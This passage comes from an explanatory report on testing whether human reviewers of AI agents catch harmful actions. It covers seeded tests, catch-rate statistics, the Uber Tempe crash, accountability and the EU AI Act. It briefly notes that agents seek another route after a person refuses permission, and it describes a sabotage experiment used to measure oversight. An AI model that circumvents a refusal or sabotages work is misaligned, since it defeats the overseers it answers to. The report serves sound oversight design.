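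The test must be harmless even if the reviewer approves it. For a permission prompt, the software can display a bad action and make the "approve" button do nothing. For finished work, it can plant the defect in a separate copy that nobody can release. This protection has to work automatically, because if someone has to remember to remove the defect, forgetting could cause the harm the company is testing for. Reviewers also need to know to treat every case as real, so that nobody ignores an emergency because it looks like a test.

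Tests should come at random times so that reviewers can't learn when to expect them, as Tesla drivers learned from predictable reminders when to touch the wheel. Some tests should come late in a long session, when Anthropic's paid testers did worst. A company that tests only in the first half-hour of the morning will probably overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

The test should continue until someone has stopped the action, because reviewers need to act on problems as well as notice them. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI did not stop the run for another two and a half hours. Salerno and colleagues write that agents look for another way to proceed after a person refuses permission, so a good test might follow a refusal with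 a second request that would have the same effect.

Reviewers should learn the result soon after they decide, with an explanation of anything they missed. Telling them each time they correctly approve a harmless action is less useful and might backfire, as constant feedback seems to do in searches for rare targets.

A low score can have several causes, and the company should find out which one applies before it acts. If reviewers miss only one kind of error, they may need training or a better prompt. If they do worse late in the day, they are probably getting too many prompts. If one person misses far more than colleagues who see the same cases, that person may need help or a different job. The company can also use these tests to measure how many more errors a second reviewer catches, as long as the two reviewers decide separately.

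### Whether reviewers can spot the fakes

If reviewers recognise the tests, their scores will be too high, and they may start looking for signs of a test instead of signs of harm. The airport study shows this is a real risk. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport. They judged 24% to contain a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% to show an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% had at least one of these problems.

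Riz à Porta and colleagues had taught the screeners for an hour which flaws to look for, and the screeners knew that every image contained a fake threat. Screeners working through a queue of passengers would probably notice fewer flaws. When asked only whether an image looked artificial, the screeners said yes for just 14% of images. Still, an earlier study that observed and interviewed screeners at work reported that they recognised some of the fakes.

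When the software added a threat to loose items in a tray, 65% of the images had a flaw or an implausible scene, compared with 8% when it added one to a bag. For an agent, the equivalent of the tray images would be a single bad command with no history behind it. Replaying a real near miss, with the messages and files that led up to it, should be harder to recognise as a test.

A company can check whether its tests are realistic by mixing old tests with real cases and asking reviewers who have not seen them to pick out the tests. If the reviewers do no better than chance, the tests are realistic enough. If they do better, the company should find out how they recognized the tests and stop counting the scores from those tests.

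### Whether testing damages trust

Reviewers may resent an employer that tries to trick them, and may become so suspicious that they refuse harmless work. The programming experiment partly supports the second concern. One participant who had failed a task said afterwards that "there might be a trap in the questions" and reported checking more thoroughly as a result. Such suspicion is useful if it helps reviewers find real errors, but harmful if they just refuse more of everything. A company should therefore report the false alarm rate alongside the catch rate.

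The resentment is harder to judge. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite research suggesting that performance feedback improves motivation, which screeners otherwise lack because they rarely see a real threat. That research supports giving people feedback, but a surprise test that could get someone fired may feel very different.

Uber did not regularly test its operators. Its rules made dismissal the penalty for using a phone, and it relied on colleagues to report each other, which gave operators a strong reason to stay silent. It seems better to tell reviewers in advance that tests will happen, keep only the timing secret, and use the first results to fix prompts and workloads. Reviewers who deliberately stop doing the job can still be disciplined.

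### Whether the results apply to real errors

Even a realistic test that reviewers accept may give a misleading score. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a related experiment, in which an AI system follows instructions to sabotage research and the company counts how often its oversight detects the sabotage. The paper warns that such an experiment "does not quite measure" the oversight a company achieves in practice. Pistillo and colleagues expect tests to overstate detection in practice, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

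Seeded tests also change what they measure. In the invented company whose agent takes 300 actions a day, the reviewer sees 30 prompts a day, of which about 0.27 are harmful. Adding one seeded test a day raises the share of bad actions from just under 1% to about 4%. If people catch a larger share of bad actions when those are more common, the reviewer will do better while the testing continues than after it stops. That is a good reason to keep testing, but a company cannot test for a month and assume that the score will hold for the rest of the year.

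The choice of cases matters at least as much. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across the programming tasks, so the same people could have looked hopeless or fairly competent depending on which defects the researchers chose. A company should therefore report results separately for each kind of harm and keep some cases the same from one period to the next. Otherwise, an apparent improvement might just mean that the tests became easier.

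For these reasons, a low score is more informative than a high one. If reviewers miss half of the tests even though they know that tests are happening, they are unlikely to do better on unexpected errors of the same kind. But even reviewers who catch nearly all of the tests might miss a real error of a kind the tests didn't include.

### How many tests are enough

A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches a share p of n tests, the Wilson formula, a standard method that works reasonably well for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval, with z = 1.96:

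- interval = [p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| Tests | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 400 | 360 | 90% | 87% to 93% |

A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 test errors might miss anywhere from 3% to 30% of such errors over the long run. Even one who catches all 20 could still miss about one in six.

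One seeded test a day would produce 20 cases with known answers in four weeks. At 0.3 harmful actions a day, the invented company would need about 67 working days, or more than three months, to accumulate 20 real cases. It also would not know how many the reviewer had missed, because a missed error may never come to light. If the reviewer stopped five harmful actions in that time, the company could not tell whether there had been five in total or 20.

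Detecting a decline takes more tests than measuring a single rate. A company needs about 62 tests before the decline and 62 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 70%. With one reviewer and one test a day, each set of 62 would take about three months. Ten reviewers could complete a set in a little over six working days, but their average could hide one person who has stopped reading.

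The catch rate can also be used to estimate roughly how many real errors reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers caught 10 of 20 seeded tests and stopped six real harmful actions in the same period. If the real errors were as difficult to catch as the tests, there were probably about 12, of which six got through. The interval for a catch rate of 10 out of 20 is 30% to 70%, so the number that got through could plausibly be from about three to 14. This range does not account for chance variation in the six that were stopped.

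The whole system catches a smaller share of harmful actions than the reviewer does, because some never reach the reviewer. The company's sorting sends only 90% of harmful actions to a person, so a reviewer who catches 90% of those stops 81% of the total. Tests placed directly in the reviewer's queue skip the sorting and cannot reveal its misses, so some tests should enter at the start, among the agent's ordinary actions. This matters most where people see very little of the agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's staff review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 internal transcripts that its monitors flag each week, after AI models have filtered and summarised them.

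### Signals for an auditor

An auditor testing whether a human check works will usually have several kinds of evidence. The table ranks the main kinds from most to least informative.

| Signal | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded catch rate | The share of known bad actions that reviewers stop | How reviewers handle harms that nobody thought to test |
| Errors discovered later | Real failures, including unexpected kinds | How many errors nobody has discovered |
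| Response time | Decisions too quick for anyone to have read the prompt | Whether a slow reviewer understood it |
| Approval rate | A sudden change that needs an explanation | Whether reviewers can tell harmful actions from harmless ones |

Errors discovered later come second as evidence only because the count is incomplete and often available only months after the decision. A single serious error can still matter more than a good test score. If a customer finds that an agent sent out private records with a reviewer's approval, the company has learned of a weakness its tests may have missed and should turn the case into a new test.

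The approval rate comes last because many different causes can produce the same number, as with Claude Code's 97%. The auditor can still use it to decide when to investigate further. If approvals rise from 90% to 99% in a month while response times halve, the auditor should run more seeded tests before concluding that the agent has improved.

None of these signals shows whether reviewers understand a long piece of work as a whole. To test this, Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a completed job and asking them to reconstruct what the agents did, why, and where someone could have intervened. A reviewer who can judge each step but cannot explain how the steps fit together will probably miss harm that develops gradually.

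### When to pause the agent

Test results protect nobody unless the company has decided in advance what it will do about bad ones. Otherwise, a manager who needs the agent's work will be tempted to explain away each poor score. Reasonable triggers for pausing the actions that depend on a reviewer include:

- five or more misses in a batch of 20 seeded tests;
- a serious real error that a reviewer approved, until someone has worked out why;
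- a test in which stopping the agent took longer than the harm would have taken;
- more prompts than the reviewers have time to read.

A reviewer who catches 90% of errors would miss five or more by chance in about 4% of batches, while one whose catch rate had fallen to 70% would do so in about 76%. A threshold lower than five would find more weak reviewers but would also pause the agent unnecessarily more often. The company can let easily reversible work continue during a pause, since nobody was relying on the reviewer to stop it.

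To keep reviewers from being overloaded, Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each one and tracking how long prompts wait, how many approvals each person gives an hour and how often people overrule the agent. If the workload exceeds the limit, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. The limit matters most in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 warnings and people could review only 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years.

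Pausing the agent whenever a reviewer misses a single test of a catastrophic action would keep it paused almost constantly, because even a reviewer with a 90% catch rate will miss at least one test in 88% of 20-test batches. If one miss is unacceptable, the action needs an automatic safeguard as well as a reviewer.

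## Who answers when the human check fails

Only the operator faced criminal charges over the Tempe crash. The NTSB had named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors, but prosecutors had to decide for themselves whether she or Uber had committed a crime.

### What the prosecutors and the court decided

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had previously worked with Uber. Because of this conflict of interest, Yavapai County took over the decision about charges. In March 2019 its county attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The one-page letter gives no reasons, so it is unclear whether Polk thought that Uber had acted acceptably or that a charge would be too hard to prove. Her decision removed the conflict of interest, so she returned the case to Maricopa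 County.

Maricopa prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. On July 28, 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) placed her on three years' supervised probation, due to end in July 2026, and required her to pay for the victims' economic losses. The court left the offence "undesignated", so a judge can later class it as a felony or a misdemeanour. Until then, Arizona law treats it as a misdemeanour for most purposes and a felony for a few, such as gun ownership.

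Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019). The settlement and the guilty plea meant no trial examined how Uber and the operator should share responsibility.

The plea also left a factual dispute unresolved, because no jury had to decide it. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, the operator's lawyers said she had been looking at Uber's staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. But she had told the NTSB that her own phone was in her purse, the work phone was on the passenger seat and she was using the dashboard tablet. If the lawyers' account were true, Uber's own software would have distracted her, and the company would bear more of the responsibility. The change of story makes their account harder to believe.

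At sentencing, the prosecutor told the judge that the operator had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. The defence replied that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was "not a question of if but when". 12News reports that her lawyer said the state government, Uber, Herzberg and the operator shared responsibility.

### Whether the NTSB ranked the causes correctly

Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, agrees with nearly all of the NTSB's analysis but calls its conclusion "nothing short of astonishing". The investigators wrote that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation and that Uber had not guarded against this. Green argues that if the operator's distraction was a normal human response to the job, the cause lies with the company that designed the job.

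Green suspects that the NTSB followed a transport safety tradition of using "probable cause" for the last event before an accident. But Herzberg's step into the car's path and the software's failure came just as late. The NTSB listed Herzberg's step only as a contributing factor, and its statement of probable cause does not mention the software's failure. Green would instead ask who had the most time, knowledge and resources to prevent the crash. By that standard, Uber, which had months to act, bears far more responsibility than the operator, who had seconds. He also ranks Herzberg as more responsible than the operator, because she could have waited for the car to pass.

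Green is right that the ranking is hard to justify, but he has not shown that the NTSB contradicted itself. Behaviour can be predictable and still be a person's own choice. A road engineer should expect some drivers to speed on a wide, empty street, but those drivers are still responsible for speeding. Similarly, Uber should have expected some operators to use their phones, and this operator still should not have used hers. Green goes too far in concluding that her looking away had no effect on the outcome, since an operator who saw Herzberg as the road straightened could have stopped or slowed considerably.

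The NTSB's recommendations do not match its ranking of causes. All six went to organisations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities and one to Uber. The investigators evidently thought that changing those organisations would do more to prevent another crash than telling operators to pay attention.

### Holding a person to a rule they can follow

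The case against the operator is strongest if it rests on her phone use rather than her inattention. She could have decided not to start a television show, even though nobody can stay fully alert through months of uneventful laps just by deciding to. She knew about Uber's phone ban, and Arizona law also forbids watching video while driving.

Uber could have made the ban more prominent. The NTSB found that it was part of a larger policy booklet and that operators did not sign it separately, as is usual in the industry. But trainers had covered it in the first week, so this is a weak excuse for someone who streamed a show for the whole trip.

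The same distinction is useful for people who review AI agents. A reviewer who installs a script to click "approve" has broken a rule that was easy to follow. One who reads 60 prompts and misses the harmful command in the sixty-first has failed at something most people do badly. A company can fairly discipline the first reviewer, but disciplining the second would probably teach colleagues to hide their mistakes.

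Blaming the operator does not reduce the blame Uber deserves, just as two people who each leave a gate unlocked can both be fully responsible for the escaped cattle.

### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) argues that a person working with an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. But a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the person closest to it.

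One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away from the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the available readings suggested there was too much water, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the trouble and had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix them.

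Elish opens her paper with the Tempe crash, but it fits her idea only partly. The operator controlled the brake, the steering wheel and her phone, but not how the software labelled Herzberg, when the alert sounded or whether a colleague sat beside her. A much clearer case is a reviewer who is asked to approve "python3 setup.py" and has no way to see what the script does. If the script then deletes a database, the log will contain the reviewer's name and the time of approval, but it may not show that the reviewer couldn't see what the script would do.

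An investigator can check for this by giving the same prompt to several of the reviewer's colleagues as a seeded test, with a similar workload and no hint of what happened. If most of them approve it too, replacing the reviewer won't prevent the next accident.

### When a human check makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green (2021) makes a related argument about the rules themselves in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green, then at the University of Michigan and not the psychologist Marc Green, examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on how officials should supervise algorithms. These algorithms help officials decide, for example, whether to release a defendant before trial or investigate a family for child neglect.

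He concludes that the policies assume people can catch an algorithm's errors, whereas most research suggests that they cannot do so reliably. Though meant to protect the public, the policies therefore remove a reason to examine a tool, because an agency can adopt an inaccurate or unfair one on the grounds that an official makes the final decision, and then blame that official when the tool goes wrong.

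Arizona's rules in 2018 worked in much this way. Uber had an operator in each car, so it was exempt from the written safety statement the state required for cars with nobody inside.

Ben Green would require an agency to justify in writing both the algorithm and any human check on it, with evidence that the check works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. His evidence concerns officials who receive advice about people, not reviewers of agents that act on their own. But he defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, and a permission prompt fits that definition.

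One reply is that somebody must still have the authority to intervene. No designer can foresee every harm, and a company where nobody can stop the agents would be worse off than one with an imperfect reviewer. Ben Green accepts this and does not want governments to abandon human judgement, but he objects to treating a person's presence as proof that a system is safe.

Another reply is that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for their decisions. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) provides some evidence for this. In its experiment, people relied less blindly on an automated aid when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This result supports asking reviewers to explain some of their approvals. It gives much less support to threatening them with dismissal or prosecution, which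 the experiment did not test and which gives people a reason to hide errors.

If only the reviewer faces consequences for a mistake, the company has little reason to pay for better prompts or a second check. It seems best to hold reviewers responsible for deliberate breaches and for explaining their decisions, and to hold the company responsible for how many harmful actions its check misses.

### What Uber's safety organisation lacked

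At the time of the crash, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. A safety plan would have set out which departments and employees had to assess risks. Without one, the job fell to the head of operations, who was also responsible for running the tests.

The group's drug-testing policy required tests before hiring, at random and after a crash, but the operator never took one. Her supervisor reached the scene soon after the crash and could have asked her to take a test, but nobody did. The NTSB concluded that drugs had not impaired the operator, but treated the lapse as a sign of how loosely Uber applied its own rules. Uber also had a written ban on phone use but seldom checked whether operators followed it.

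After the crash, Uber created a separate safety department and hired people with long experience in the field to lead it. It moved the training and operational safety teams out of the operations department, so they no longer reported to the people running the tests.

### A safety management system for agents

Uber also began to set up a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. These systems are standard in aviation and have four parts.

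| Part | Purpose | Uber's failing | What a company running agents could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets out methods and responsibilities | No safety plan or dedicated manager | Name an owner of the human check and say who can halt the agents |
| Safety risk management | Decides when a risk needs a new or different control | Too few protections besides the operator | Record every safeguard that someone switches off and what replaces it |
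| Safety assurance | Keeps checking whether the controls work | Managers seldom watched the videos | Run seeded tests and report the results to the owner |
| Safety promotion | Trains people and keeps them informed | Staff did not individually acknowledge the rules | Teach reviewers how the agent fails and encourage them to report problems |

The person who answers for the human check should be a manager who can change the prompts, the staffing and the agents' permissions. Reviewers usually control none of these, so making them answerable would create a moral crumple zone, in which they take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The manager's own targets also should not depend on the agents' output. Uber's head of operations had a similar conflict of interest.

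Reviewers need the power to halt work without first persuading that manager. Marc Green writes that an Uber engineer raised concerns a few days before the crash and that the company did nothing. Uber later let any employee report a safety concern and request that testing stop. A request can still wait for an answer, so for agents it would be safer to let any reviewer pause the work immediately and let only the owner restart it. Some pauses will be unnecessary, but the company should accept them, because a reviewer who gets into trouble for a false alarm will hesitate next time.

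A record of disabled safeguards might have been the most useful of these measures in Tempe. By March 2018, Uber's record could have contained roughly the following.

| Safeguard removed or limited | Uber's reason | What Uber relied on instead |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking | Conflicts with Uber's radars and brake commands | Uber's software and the operator |
| Immediate hard braking by Uber's software | False alarms | The operator |
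| Second person in the car | More cars in use and simpler note-taking | The remaining operator |

A manager could defend each decision, but all three relied on the same person, as the last column shows. The NTSB pointed out that the danger of removing one layer of protection depends on how good the others are. Nobody can judge that danger if different teams remove different layers and no one keeps a list.

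An entry for an agent might record that a developer turned off prompts for shell commands on June 3 to finish a database move, and that a sandbox limits the damage until the prompts return on June 10. Without an end date, a setting chosen for one afternoon can last for years.

We don't know how much a full safety management system would have helped Uber. The company expected to need four or five years to complete one, and it sold the Advanced Technologies Group to Aurora, another self-driving developer, in early 2021. Such a system can also turn into paperwork that reassures managers without protecting anyone. Safety assurance is the best defence against that, if the owner sees bad results as well as good ones. A small company can start without a safety department. In a day, it can name an owner, give reviewers a stop button and begin a list of disabled safeguards.

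### What the NTSB asked regulators to do

The NTSB has no power to make companies do any of this. It can only make recommendations, and in December 2019 the NTSB (2019) sent two to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. It asked NHTSA to:

- require companies that test automated driving systems on public roads to submit a report assessing their own safety;
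- evaluate those reports, including whether each company adequately monitors its operators' attention.

NHTSA already invited companies to publish such reports voluntarily but had no process for judging whether they were adequate. In its March 2020 reply, it declined to make them compulsory (NHTSA, 2020). It argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate the information, and that the voluntary approach was the quickest way to improve openness and safety. It promised to reconsider when there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to class both recommendations as open with an acceptable response. Four months earlier, Sumwalt had told the Senate that the NTSB rated NHTSA's response to a different recommendation, on partial automation, as unacceptable.

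NHTSA's argument was reasonable for the technology, because a regulator that cannot say how well software should recognise pedestrians will struggle to grade a report on the subject. Sumwalt acknowledged this difficulty but argued that without a precise measure, it was more important to assess a company's safety plan as a whole. NHTSA's argument is much weaker for the human backup. An official needs no industry consensus to ask how often a company watches its videos of operators, a question Uber could not have answered well.

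The NTSB also asked Arizona to require companies to submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate the plan before letting a company test automated vehicles. This is close to Ben Green's proposal for government algorithms, except that experts would decide instead of the public.

A badly chosen reporting rule can make oversight worse. California requires companies to report each year how often the computers in their test cars disengage. The NTSB notes the criticism that a company could improve its figures by letting the computer stay in control in riskier situations. A rule that made companies publish how often reviewers overrule AI agents would have the same weakness, because a company could lower the number by asking reviewers about fewer doubtful actions.

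### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has gone further and written human oversight into law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that ranks job candidates would count as high-risk, but one that only edits a company's software normally would not.

Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

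- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

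Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the system appears to pose a serious risk, the deployer must suspend its use and alert the authorities.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws.

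The articles cover several weaknesses that the Tempe crash exposed, including unclear limits and missing authority, but they are weaker on attention. The requirement to be aware of automation bias is modest, because people who know about a bias can still have it. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* knew that silent defects were possible and still missed most of them. A stop button is also of limited use if the agent can finish a deletion before anyone reaches it.

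### Whether a logged approval would satisfy the law

Suppose an AI recruitment agent rejects 200 applicants, and the log shows that an employee approved each rejection within three seconds. The employer could prove that a person had the final say, but would have more trouble proving that the person understood the agent's reasons, had time to consider them or felt free to disagree. On a plain reading of Articles 14 and 26, the log alone would not be enough to show adequate human oversight.

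European data protection authorities have taken this view of a similar rule in EU privacy law, which restricts important decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. In 2018 guidance, they wrote that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch and does not explicitly require a deployer to test its reviewers. An employer could train its reviewers, give them authority and a stop button, and still have a check that misses most errors. Ben Green's criticism would then apply to the Act itself, since it would allow a human check without evidence that the check worked.

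Technical standards could close some of this gap. A provider that follows a European standard written for the Act is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published a reference to it. The European Commission proposed the postponement in 2025 largely because these standards were late. A standard that required providers to measure how many errors overseers catch would help auditors check whether people can oversee a system "effectively", as Article 14 requires. If the standard required only a confirmation button and a log, providers could easily comply even when nobody performed the check.

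A deployer can prepare for either outcome by recording more than the approval. For each decision, it could store what the prompt showed, how long the reviewer took, how many prompts they had already handled that day, and the team's latest results on seeded tests. These records would also protect the reviewer, because an investigator could see whether anyone in that position had a fair chance of catching the mistake.
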